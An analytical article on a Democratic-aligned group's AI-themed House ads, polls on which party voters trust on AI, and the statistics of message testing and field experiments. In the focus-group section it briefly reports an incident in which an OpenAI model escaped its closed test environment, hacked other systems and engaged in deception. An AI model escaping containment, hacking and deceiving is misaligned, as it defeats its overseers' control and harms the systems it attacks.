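Flaherty told Politico that the House campaign was "as much an experiment as it is an ad buy". Curi called it one of a few key tests of how far worry about AI would sway the election.

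A scientific experiment would have needed a randomly chosen comparison group. Neither Politico's account, as relayed, nor Axios' mentions one, a survey after the advertisements, or any plan to publish results. The group chose its four House targets because they had cast the vote it wanted to attack and represented competitive districts in states that could decide the presidency. Those are sensible reasons for buying advertisements, but they also mean that the four districts differed from most others before the first advertisement ran.

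The group already had several versions of its message, so it could have built a better test into the campaign without much difficulty. It could have shown the chatbot version in some randomly chosen areas and the data center version in others, kept a few areas free of both, and surveyed voters in all of them. The advertisements would have reached fewer voters, and campaigns are reluctant to hold back advertisements in a close race three weeks before an election. The group may have run such a test and kept it private.

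Flaherty probably meant an experiment in the everyday sense of trying something to see how it goes, which can still be worth doing. A group that has made and aired AI advertisements knows what they cost, which claims television stations and fact-checkers object to, and how the other side responds. It can also show cautious candidates that somebody has run on the issue without disaster. Ganapathy went further and said there was "zero risk to being anti-Big Tech CEO at this moment". The group should want to test this claim, since a message about the end of the world might put off some of the voters it was meant to win. The group could find this out only by comparing people who had seen the message with people who had not.

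Voters in Van Orden's district were also seeing a different dispute about AI. *Cooke Campaign Demands Van Orden Stop Using AI Deepfake Attack Ads* (Lehr, 2026) reports that Cooke's campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter at the start of October, alleging that Van Orden was defaming her with fake videos made with AI. A voter there who came to distrust him over AI might have been thinking of those videos without ever having seen a Tomorrow Together advertisement.

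## What polls say voters think about AI

Tomorrow Together hired the polling firm Workbench Strategy to survey voters in the four House districts where the group advertised. It shared the polls with Axios, and Curi reported that voters there trusted Democrats over Republicans to hold AI executives accountable by 7 to 10 points, depending on the district. They were more concerned about efforts to block state AI regulation than about data center controversies. Majorities in all four districts said a candidate's position on AI mattered to their vote, and voters broadly supported holding AI companies liable for harm and making data centers cover utility costs.

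The Axios article gives no sample sizes, interview dates or question wording, and no fuller release was easy to find in early December. The article also does not report whether voters could answer that they trusted neither party, which can greatly change the result.

### How precise the trust lead could be

Pollsters interview a sample of voters, so their results will differ somewhat from what they would get by interviewing everyone. If a pollster drew many random samples, about 95% of the results would fall within the margin of error of the true figure. The margin on a lead is larger than the margin on one party's share, because a voter who switches parties changes the lead by two votes.

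Suppose that Workbench interviewed 500 people in a district, and that 43% trusted Democrats more and 35% trusted Republicans more. All three numbers are assumptions, since the real ones are not public. The margin of error on the 8-point lead would then be

1.96 × √[(0.43 + 0.35 − 0.08²) / 500] ≈ 0.077

or about 7.7 points, so the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to almost 16. The margin on the Democrats' 43% alone would be only 4.3 points.

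Averaging four independent polls of that size halves the margin of error to about 3.9 points, so an average lead of 8 or 9 points would be hard to explain by chance. But a 3-point gap between two such polls has a margin of error of about 11 points, so nobody could tell from these results that AI was a better issue for Democrats in one district than in another.

In practice the margins are usually wider. Some groups answer surveys less often than others, so pollsters give their answers extra weight, which makes the results less precise. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in September and reported a margin of 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 for a simple random sample of that size. If Workbench lost as much precision, the margin would be about 10.5 points on each lead and about 5.3 on the average.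 Some published margins don't account for this loss. According to the methodology statement for one Cook Political Report (2026) poll, its margin makes no such adjustment, part of the sample was not randomly selected, and the pollsters supplied a margin mainly because people expect one.

### How an internal poll can mislead

An internal poll is one that a campaign or group with a stake in the result commissions, then chooses what to release. Averaging several internal polls reduces random error but not the errors they share. If a question's wording adds 5 points to the Democrats' lead in every district, it also adds 5 points to the average.

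Polls on which party voters trust on AI depend a lot on how the question is worded. A question that uses the phrase "hold AI executives accountable" probably favors Democrats, since voters tend to see them as more willing to regulate big companies. A question about keeping the United States ahead of China in AI might favor Republicans. Neither question would show which party voters trust on AI in general.

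The comparison between state regulation and data centers has a related weakness. Voters already had opinions about data centers, but many had probably never thought about preemption, or blocking state rules, before the interview and would have learned about it from a sentence the pollster wrote. The result is decent evidence that people dislike preemption once somebody explains it, but weaker evidence that they were already worried about it. Data centers are also a hard issue to compare against, because seven in 10 Americans oppose building them locally, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

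Publishing only some poll results can mislead readers even when every question is fair. If a group commissioned five separate polls of 500 people each in a district where voters trust the parties equally, and published only the one most favorable to its side, that poll would show a lead of about 4.6 points on average, purely by chance. There is no sign that Tomorrow Together did this, but readers can't rule it out without knowing what else it asked.

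Republicans had already published a poll that favored their side on the bill Tomorrow Together attacked. In August 2025 the House Republicans' campaign committee, the NRCC (2025), announced that Trump's tax and spending bill gave Van Orden "a decisive messaging advantage", and it made the same claim about Ciscomani in nearly the same words. Both claims relied on one survey of 46 House districts, in which voters said they would be more likely to support a Republican who had voted for "the largest middle-class tax cut in generations". Even if the committee interviewed 1,000 people, only about 22 on average would have lived in each district. Each party could produce a poll showing that the same vote helped it, because one described the vote as a tax cut and the other as a favor to AI companies.

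A sponsor can also choose to poll places likely to give favorable results. An ArcaMax column discusses a conservative group's surveys of nine House districts, in which Republican incumbents led in all but one. Those results were less encouraging for the party than they looked, because only one of the nine districts, Ciscomani's, was near the center of the fight for the House. Tomorrow Together's choice of districts is less of a problem because it polled where it planned to advertise, but those districts don't represent the country as a whole.

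Some of the Democrats' 7-to-10-point lead on trust probably came from people who were already voting Democratic and would trust the party on most subjects. In the Wisconsin district, Cooke's campaign released two polls that had her ahead of Van Orden, first by 49% to 48% and then by 50% to 46%, according to press releases on WisPolitics. *New HMP Polling Shows Rebecca Cooke Leading Derrick Van Orden in WI-03* (2025), an October release from House Majority PAC, a Democratic super PAC, had her ahead by 2 points. Impact Research's *House Battleground Issues Poll* (2026) found a narrow Democratic advantage across battleground districts in the spring. If Democrats led by 7 points on AI accountability in a district where they led by 4 in the vote, the issue would account for only about 3 points of that lead.

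The group was about to spend $4 million on these districts, so it had good reason to want accurate polling for its own use. Any distortion more likely came from what it chose to release than from how Workbench did the interviews.

### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Curi took the Workbench results as a sign of a shift because voters in earlier national polls had been unsure which party to trust. Flaherty made a similar claim after the election when he told AP that Democrats now had the lead. But showing a shift requires asking similar people the same question twice. AP-NORC, whose poll Curi used for comparison, asked adults nationwide about handling AI in general, while Workbench asked voters in four competitive districts about holding executives accountable.

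The parties were nearly tied on AI in the AP-NORC poll. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Accounting for weighting, the margin of error on the 2-point Democratic lead is nearly 4 points.

Two polls from earlier in the year asked similar questions. NBC News surveyed 1,000 registered voters, who did not trust either party to handle AI adequately, according to The Washington Times (2026). The exact shares in the table come from *NBC Poll*, Particle.news' summary of the coverage. The Fox News (2026) poll seems to have pressed people to choose a party, since 97% did.

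| Poll (2026) | People interviewed | Democrats | Republicans | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, 27 February–3 March | 1,000 registered voters | 19% | 20% | 33%, and another 24% said the parties were about the same |
| Fox News, 17–20 April | 1,001 registered voters | 51% | 46% | Apparently not offered |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 23% | 21% | 39% |
| Workbench Strategy, dates not published | Voters in four House districts, number not published | Ahead by 7 to 10 points | | Not published |

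Most of the large difference between the Fox result and the other two disappears if one counts only the people who chose a party. Democrats had 49% of them in the NBC poll, 53% in the Fox poll and 52% in the AP-NORC poll. Democrats therefore had at most a slight edge, with no sign that it grew between April and the end of September. Trust could have shifted in October, when both parties were advertising heavily, but only a later national poll could show that.

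Flaherty could reasonably reply that people who distrust both parties still have to choose one if they vote, so a forced choice may reveal which way they lean. In the Fox poll, 54% of independents and 13% of Republicans chose Democrats on AI. But the large "neither" group in the AP-NORC poll suggests that many of these preferences are weak, and that a Republican who broke with Trump on AI could win back some of these voters.

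*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults in the same AP-NORC poll disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but only 23% trusted Democrats more. Most of those who disapproved had not concluded that Democrats would do better, which is perhaps the most useful result for a group deciding what to research. Attack ads can increase disapproval of Trump's handling of AI but may do little to build trust in Democrats.

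### What national polls find about AI itself

Poll results are much more consistent on the technology than on the parties. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had reported 63%, 19% and 2% for the same three answers. Pew's respondents could also say they were not sure, and 16% did. That option seems to have drawn people almost entirely from the other two answers rather than from "too quickly", although opinion could also have shifted in the seven months between the surveys.

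Wording matters more for some questions. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the research site Our World in Data. In June, Pew asked whether people were more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both, and 52% said concerned, 9% excited and 37% equally both. In March, Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. People who are mildly positive will often take a middle answer if there is one, so the gap between 34% and 9% does not mean that optimism fell that much between March and June.

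The other three surveys, from Gallup, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, all found more negative views of AI than positive ones. Strong views were also mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Roser included only surveys with probability samples, in which pollsters chose people at random from the population, usually by phone number or address. He left out polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join. Such polls can be very inaccurate. In his example, 20% of Americans under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a probability sample the same question, 3% agreed.

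Opinion has also become more negative. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, and by 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. According to Gallup (2026), 47% of people aged 18 to 29 now think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes the total of 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That's a fair reading, but "could potentially" includes very small risks. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is 50% could both sensibly say they were somewhat concerned.

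In the same poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. The group's "end of the world" advertisements might therefore reach more people if they focused on criminals or governments misusing AI rather than on machines escaping control. The poll also found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed.

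The industry would object that this question mentions only one drawback of the standards and leaves out the possibility that China would move ahead or that small companies could not afford to comply. In the AP-NORC poll, however, about eight in 10 adults considered keeping AI under human control a highly important goal for government policy on AI, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. The China argument might still reduce support for regulation, but it probably wouldn't reverse it.

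### Differences between Democrats and Republicans

The gap between the parties varies by question. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so its result deserves more caution. Republicans are often worried about AI, but they are less likely than Democrats to feel strongly about it.

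Results for one party's voters are also less precise, because they come from fewer interviews. In a May poll of 1,117 adults, AP-NORC (2026) reported a margin of error of 3.8 points for the whole sample, but 5.8 for Democrats and 5.9 for Republicans. The margin on the difference between the parties would be about 8 points, so a 7-point gap in a poll of that size could easily be chance. Pew interviewed three times as many people, so its gap is probably real.

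That gap is new. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. By June 2025 the two were level, at 50% for Republicans and 51% for Democrats, according to a Pew analysis reposted by prorevnews (2026) in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*. Over the following year the Republican figure barely moved, while the Democratic figure rose 5 points. Trump's enthusiasm for the industry had not made his voters less worried about AI, at least by June.

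Some Republicans now agree with Democrats about AI, which is encouraging for Democrats who hope to win them over. But voters often adopt their party's position once an issue becomes a familiar partisan fight, and a well-funded Democratic campaign could help turn AI into one. Democrats might then gain a clearer advantage with their own voters but lose these Republicans. Repeated polls with results broken down by party would show whether this was happening.

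### The poll on AI campaign money

In October, the advocacy group Guardrails Action released a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, all of which had close Senate races. The group is affiliated with Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that opposes AI industry spending, so this was another poll whose sponsor had a stake in the result. Three quarters of the voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC, according to *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026). One in four said they would vote for a candidate from the other party who firmly opposed AI companies and new data centers.

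Charles Blaettler, the political director of Guardrails Alliance, said that AI super PACs were "more toxic with voters" than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) used the comparison with AIPAC as its headline. These comparisons may be the most informative part of the survey, because general hostility to money in politics should affect all four about equally.

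The coverage does not give the question's exact wording. The question as Landymore reports it is odd, because no candidate can legally accept a donation from a super PAC. Super PACs usually buy their own advertisements, sometimes without the candidate wanting them. Voters may judge a candidate less harshly for having that support than for taking a check.

Answers to "less likely" questions also tend to overstate an issue's effect on votes. A loyal Democrat in Ohio who was never going to vote for Husted can truthfully say that AI money makes her less likely to do so, but her vote stays the same. Other respondents choose "less likely" to show disapproval. The claim about switching parties is even harder to take literally. If an election were tied at 500 votes each and a quarter of one candidate's supporters switched to the other, the result would be 625 to 375, a 25-point margin. Very few issues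 have ever moved a modern Senate race that much.

### Direction and importance

These polls are good evidence of which way public opinion on AI leans. Pollsters with different methods and sponsors find that most Americans, including many Republicans, are wary of AI and want more regulation of it. Groups that favor regulation get much the same results as independent pollsters. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) found that battleground voters wanted guardrails on AI, in surveys that covered three of Tomorrow Together's four House districts.

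Polls are much worse at measuring how much an issue matters to voters. The Workbench finding that AI positions mattered to most people's votes probably has the same weakness as the exit poll result on data centers, since people call most things important when they don't have to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, for example, majorities gave high importance to economic growth, human control of AI, protecting workers and limiting environmental harm. A ranking like Blue Rose's is a better measure, as is asking people what matters most before mentioning AI.

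The large AI super PACs seem to have doubted that AI would decide many votes. Advertisements from both super PAC networks largely avoided the issue, even though Public First had public opinion on its side (Curi 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*).

A pollster could also ask voters to weigh AI directly against other issues. For example, Workbench could have asked voters to choose between a candidate who shared their views on taxes and one who shared their views on AI. The results that Tomorrow Together gave Axios do not include a question like that.

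## How researchers test which messages change votes

Tomorrow Together had not published its research method by early December, but a program like this can use four standard tools. Researchers can listen to a few voters at length in focus groups, or poll a larger number about which messages they find convincing. They can also run randomized message tests, which measure whether a message changes how people say they will vote. Finally, researchers can run field experiments to test whether real campaigning changes how people actually vote, or changes their opinions some time later.

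### Focus groups

In a focus group, a moderator talks with perhaps eight or ten people for an hour or two. Some researchers add a dial test, in which participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which sentence made them respond less favorably.

The research firm Engagious tested AI messages this way in the summer of 2026, according to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). It ran two rounds of groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of a recent incident involving Hugging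 Face, a site where developers share AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer sounded to them like fearmongering.

That is a valuable lead, especially for a group that expects more incidents. But Engagious describes the change as "a sizable persuasive effect", which is more than focus groups can establish. The researchers had also changed other parts of the script. They replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with the argument that it is dehumanizing, and they acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. They did not randomly assign participants to the old or new script. The summary also covers only how people reacted to AI risk, not how they would vote.

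Focus groups are better at finding words and objections a researcher would not have thought of. Conservatives in these groups disliked the idea of "more regulation" but were more receptive to specific measures, such as a way to shut down an AI system in a crisis. Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China. A researcher could turn both findings into messages and test them on thousands of people.

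### Asking people what convinces them

Researchers can show voters a dozen messages in a poll and ask which is most convincing, or which problem worries them most. This is quick and cheap, but the answers may not identify the message that changes the most votes.

In March 2026, Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, published *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* for the climate coalition America Is All In. The firm showed people random pairs of concerns about data centers and asked which worried them more. Higher utility bills won 64% of their matchups, more than any other concern. But when the firm tested messages for candidates for governor, two attacks on data centers that mentioned energy costs raised support by only 0.6 points each, while a message about keeping humans in charge of high-stakes decisions raised it by 1.9 points.

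People can say whether they agree with a message, but they can't know how they would have voted without it. Many of those who like a message already support the candidate. Suppose 600 of 1,000 voters call a message convincing, but 595 of them were going to vote for the candidate anyway. The message can win her at most five votes. If only 300 find another message convincing but 20 of them switch to her, the less popular message is better. People may also agree with an argument but learn nothing from it because it is so familiar. Higher electric bills could be an example, since many voters had already heard about them.

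Party labels in a poll question can also affect the answers. In polling published in April by the Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank, about 70% of people supported making AI companies pay the full cost of their data centers' power. The question attributed the idea to "some Democrats", and 42% of Trump voters supported it. The poll also described a Republican proposal for companies to supply their own power voluntarily, which 93% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters supported. Only the first plan was mandatory, but both were meant to protect electricity prices, so the party names probably explain a good part of the difference.

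Some polls come closer to measuring votes by asking people how they would vote after they read messages. Future Majority's *Leadership 2028* (2026) did this in Arizona, where Senator Mark Kelly led Vice President JD Vance by 47% to 46% among voters who had read messages about several possible candidates. The result describes how informed voters might choose, but the researchers would need a comparison group to learn how much the messages changed those choices.

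### A message test from start to finish

Suppose that Tomorrow Together wants to know whether a message about chatbots and children helps Democratic candidates for the House. A standard test would go like this:

1. The researchers recruit 20,000 voters online and screen out bots and people who aren't paying attention.
2. They ask everyone about age, education, party and political views.
3. A computer assigns each person at random to one of two groups. One group watches the AI message, and the other watches a placebo, meaning a video on an unrelated subject, such as texting while driving.
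4. The researchers ask everyone the same question about how they will vote.
5. They subtract the Democratic share in the placebo group from the share in the AI group.

A treatment effect is the difference in outcome between people who saw a message and similar people who did not. If 48% of the AI group and 46.5% of the placebo group choose the Democrat, the treatment effect is 1.5 points. Random assignment makes the two groups similar. With 10,000 people in each, loyal Democrats, worried parents and people who hate all politicians will be spread almost evenly between them, so the message is the only large difference left.

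Small differences still arise by chance. In this example, the 95% range is about 0.1 to 2.9 points, so the message probably helps, but the researchers could not tell whether it helps a little or a lot.

The questions in step 2 reduce that uncertainty. Most people vote for their usual party, so researchers can predict much of each person's answer from their party and past opinions, then look for the message's effect in the part they couldn't predict.

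### How many people a test needs

Researchers normally want a test large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, which they call 80% power. They also want no more than a 5% chance of declaring an effect when there is none. When about half of the people in each group support the candidate, the number needed is

people per group = 3.92 / (effect squared)

with the effect written as a fraction, so that 2 points is 0.02. The formula follows from how much yes-or-no answers vary. When support is 50%, the variance of one person's answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the variance of the difference between two groups of n people is 2 × 0.25 / n. The effect has to be 2.8 times the square root of that number, where 2.8 is 1.96 for the 5% significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% power. Solving for n gives 0.5 × 2.8² = 3.92 on top.

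Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants, because the sample-size formula squares the effect. Practitioners put the price at about $2.50 per participant, according to *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024). The table uses that price for a test with one message and one placebo.

| Effect to detect | People per group | Cost of both groups |
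|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,570 | about $7,800 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | $49,000 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | $196,000 |
| 0.5 points | 156,800 | $784,000 |

At that price, Tomorrow Together could recruit 440,000 participants with its whole $1.1 million. A more realistic plan might test 20 videos against one placebo, with 9,800 people in each of the 21 groups. The participants would cost about $515,000. Producing the videos would add $300,000 at $15,000 each, another practitioners' figure from Hewitt and colleagues. That would leave about $285,000 for focus groups, staff and repeat tests. Prices may have risen since, and participants are harder to find in a few swing districts than nationwide.

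By the simple formula, this plan could reliably detect only effects of 2 points or more. If good background questions explained three quarters of the variation in people's votes, researchers would need only a quarter as many participants, and 9,800 per group would be enough to detect a 1-point effect.

Finding the best message is harder than finding one that works. If one message has a 1.5-point effect and another has a 1-point effect, a test has to detect a half-point difference, and that comparison alone could take most of the budget. A program like this can probably separate good messages from useless ones, but the exact order of its top five is not very reliable.

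Commercial tests are often far smaller. Blue Rose Research tested 21 messages on 5,474 people in four days for *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026). If each person saw one message or a placebo, each group had about 250 people, enough by the simple formula to detect an effect of 12 or 13 points. The firm may have shown each person several messages or combined the results with earlier tests, either of which would let it detect smaller effects.

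Small tests also exaggerate the effect of the top-scoring message. Suppose 20 messages all have a true effect of 1 point, and each is shown to 500 people, with a placebo group of the same size. By chance, the top scorer would on average appear to have an effect of about 5 points. Researchers can correct for this by retesting the top few messages on new people and relying only on the second result.

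### What earlier message tests found

The largest published collection of message tests comes from campaigns. Hewitt and colleagues analyzed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning groups ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that sells message tests. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. The researchers had every test that met their criteria, so campaigns could not hide failed tests, which is a big advantage over most evidence about political advertising.

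The average advertisement raised support by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidential level, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The presidential figure is the most relevant for a group preparing for 2028. Voters usually know a lot about presidential candidates already, so they learn less from another advertisement.

Some advertisements were more persuasive than others. The standard deviation of the true effects, a measure of how widely they spread around the average, was 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points in the three sets of races. (The 2018 figure comes from the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. The article's text has 1.5.) These spreads are large relative to the small average effects. Advertisements were commonly 50% more or 50% less persuasive than the average.

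Research assistants also coded the advertisements for features that academics and consultants think are important, such as anger, testimonials, facts about policy and the sex of the speaker. Only one feature, how "pushy" an advertisement was, had a statistically significant effect in the same direction in every kind of race where the researchers measured it. It improved people's opinion of the candidate but not their intention to vote for her.

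Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people, running experiments weekly during the campaign. The effects were small regardless of who sent the message or who received it.

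These results are a reason to be cautious about general rules for messages, including new ones. Grow Progress, another company that sells tests, assigned 6,000 adults to see either a placebo or one of six messages about living costs or health care. It found that contrast messages, which pair an attack with an alternative, beat purely negative and purely positive ones. Tomorrow Together's House advertisements seem to have been mostly attacks, so the group has good reason to test contrast messages about AI. But one experiment with fewer than 900 people per group does not overturn Hewitt and colleagues' finding that no tone has a consistent advantage.

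They do think testing is worth the money. In their simulations of a campaign with $5 million for advertising and testing, testing raised the number of votes gained from 25,000 to about 40,000. The best share of the budget to spend on testing was about 10% to 13%. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, so they stand to benefit from that advice, but the university researchers analyzed the data independently. At those percentages, spending $1.1 million on testing would suit a total budget of roughly $8.5 million to $11 million. Tomorrow Together spent less than that in the midterms, but other Democratic campaigns could also use its findings.

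### Field experiments

Field experiments test real campaigning. In one design, researchers randomly choose whole areas to receive advertisements, then compare official election results between areas that received them and areas that didn't. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) did this with online advertisements that were shown more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. This design needs no survey, so people can't distort the results by misreporting their vote or trying to please an interviewer.

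Researchers can also follow individual voters. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, describe how they worked with a canvassing organization:

- The organization invited voters by mail to take online surveys with dozens of questions, many of them unrelated to the election, so that people would not connect the survey with the campaign.
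- Canvassers later visited these voters, who heard either a political message or a placebo. Both scripts began the same way and separated only after the canvasser had confirmed who was at the door.
- The organization then surveyed everyone the canvassers had reached, and the researchers compared the two groups.

In a 2018 paper, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined nine studies of canvassing by the group Working America with 40 earlier experiments on mail, phone calls, visits and advertising. In general elections, the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. Their best guess was that contact within two months of election day persuades one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate was one in 175. If a campaign reached all 350,000 voters in a House race, one in 800 would be about 440 votes, enough to decide only a very close race.

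The evidence is weaker for television than for canvassing or mail. Television field experiments are so expensive that the collection included only one published experiment on candidates' TV ads. Proving that an effect is exactly zero is also very difficult. By the formula above, detecting an effect on one voter in 800 would take about 2.5 million people per group.

Kalla and Broockman did find that campaigns persuaded people in primaries and ballot measure elections, where voters can't simply follow their party. So a good AI message might persuade more voters in the 2028 Democratic primaries, or in a local vote on a data center, than in the general election that Tomorrow Together is preparing for.

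They also found that campaigns persuaded voters in general elections when the opposing candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find voters it could persuade. Support for blocking state AI laws may be that unpopular. The canvassing organization found persuadable voters by running large field experiments early in the campaign, then concentrated on the kinds of people who had responded. According to Good Authority, a political science site, this kind of targeting works better than relying on polls, focus groups or instinct. But the targeting succeeded only in some elections, and $1.1 million would not pay for much of it.

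### Tests of AI messages so far

Most of the tests of AI messages from 2026 come from firms and groups that want Democrats to win. The table shows results for seven of the messages for governors Blue Rose tested for America Is All In. The percentile presumably compares each message with others the firm has tested.

| Message | Effect on support | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| People, not machines, should make decisions on health care, jobs and legal rights | +1.9 points | 95th |
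| Protection from AI scams, fake voices and deepfakes | +1.7 | 92nd |
| Consent and payment for artists and writers | +1.3 | 69th |
| Children's safety, with age checks and a ban on companion bots | +1.3 | 68th |
| Guardrails on data centers, against Trump and technology billionaires | +0.6 | 30th |
| A governor who opposes data centers that shift costs onto communities | +0.6 | 28th |
| AI for extreme weather warnings | +0.4 | 20th |

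If these results hold up, Tomorrow Together's October advertisements left out the two strongest themes, human decisions and fraud, and used one of the weakest. But the presentation gives no sample size for the message tests. A simple test would need about 23,000 people in each group to detect the 1.3-point gap between the top message and the data center messages. The messages also differ in more than their subject. One data center message attacks Trump and his donors and mentions pollution, so its poor result may have little to do with data centers. The children's message calls for "one national standard with no loopholes", so its result is not evidence for a message defending state AI laws.

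The Center for American Progress also measured effects on votes and found that seven messages about electricity bills raised support for House Democrats by 1.1 to 1.8 points. None of those messages mentioned AI or data centers. The group published only levels of support for its data center policies, so its results don't show whether a popular data center policy would also win votes.

Messages about jobs did well in a much larger set of tests. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines experiments on more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos, from January 2025 to March 2026. Videos with a populist message about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. According to the example script, AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years while corporations keep the profits. The script then promises workers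 replaced by AI a new job, health care and housing, paid for by corporations and billionaires.

In its response, *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF argues that the 75% figure has no credible basis and that mainstream economic research doesn't support anything close to it. ITIF accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation" and criticizes the report's poll questions, which asked people to choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit while eliminating jobs.

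The complaint about leading questions is fair for the poll results but weaker for the experiments, where a leading question would affect both groups. The complaint about the 75% figure is more serious, because the script presents a highly contested forecast as settled. A message test measures only whether a claim persuades people, and false claims can be very persuasive. An opponent would attack the number as soon as the advertisement ran, and the published results don't show how much of the effect would survive.

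Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* warns that a topic's average mostly reflects how good its messages were, and that the best advertisements can persuade people on any topic. If Blue Rose's clients made their most imaginative videos about AI, the comparison between topics would make AI look like a strong subject. A fairer test would have the same team write several messages on each topic, at the same length and with the same speaker.

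There is less evidence on messages about catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that warnings of human extinction have not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see little connection to their own lives. Results from the Engagious groups partly support this, since abstract warnings failed with conservatives and a concrete incident seemed to work. Neither source measured votes, and no published randomized test of how a catastrophe message affects vote choice was easy to find. Tomorrow Together could run such a test for about $73,500, at $2.50 per person, with three groups of 9,800 people each. One group would hear the executives' warnings, one would hear about the incident and one would see a placebo.

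### Why a winning message may fail in a campaign

Anat Shenker-Osorio, a Democratic message consultant, argues in *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight* that people in a message test pay more attention than people at home. Researchers pay participants to watch a message once, without interruption, and immediately ask about their vote. Voters at home are cooking, scrolling or breaking up fights between their children. She thinks tests therefore favor calm, reasonable arguments that nobody would stop to watch or repeat to a friend.

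Shenker-Osorio cites the 2004 attack on John Kerry's military record, which she says tested badly at first and then damaged him through repetition. It shows how testing a message after a single viewing could mislead researchers, but it is one case, chosen after the fact, and nobody knows how Kerry would have done without the attack. She uses experiments herself to improve how she makes an argument, but she objects to letting them decide which positions to take.

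The Swayable study estimates that an advertisement's effect in a survey is about 100 times its effect in the field, so 1.5 points in a test becomes about 0.015 points in a campaign. A test can still identify the better advertisement if all effects shrink by the same proportion. Hewitt and colleagues rely on that assumption and say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested it directly. Encouragingly, other research has found that messages that do well in surveys also tend to do well in measures of behavior. But people might also be quickest to forget an advertisement that has a strong immediate effect.

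Research that starts two years before an election especially risks measuring effects that fade before people vote. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns often persuaded voters they contacted months ahead, when researchers measured the effect immediately. In the two earlier studies where researchers measured again later, the effect had faded. The same kind of contact usually had no effect close to election day, when voters had heard from both sides. Messages about AI in early 2027 would have the same advantage as other early contact, because many voters will be hearing the arguments for the first time and Republicans may not yet have settled on a reply.

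Tomorrow Together could make its tests harder to pass. It could follow each AI message with the strongest Republican answer, perhaps about China or the cost of 50 different state laws, before asking people how they would vote. It could also survey the same people again a month later. Both changes would make the effects smaller and the tests more expensive, since some people never answer a second survey. But a message that still worked would be much more useful to a presidential campaign.

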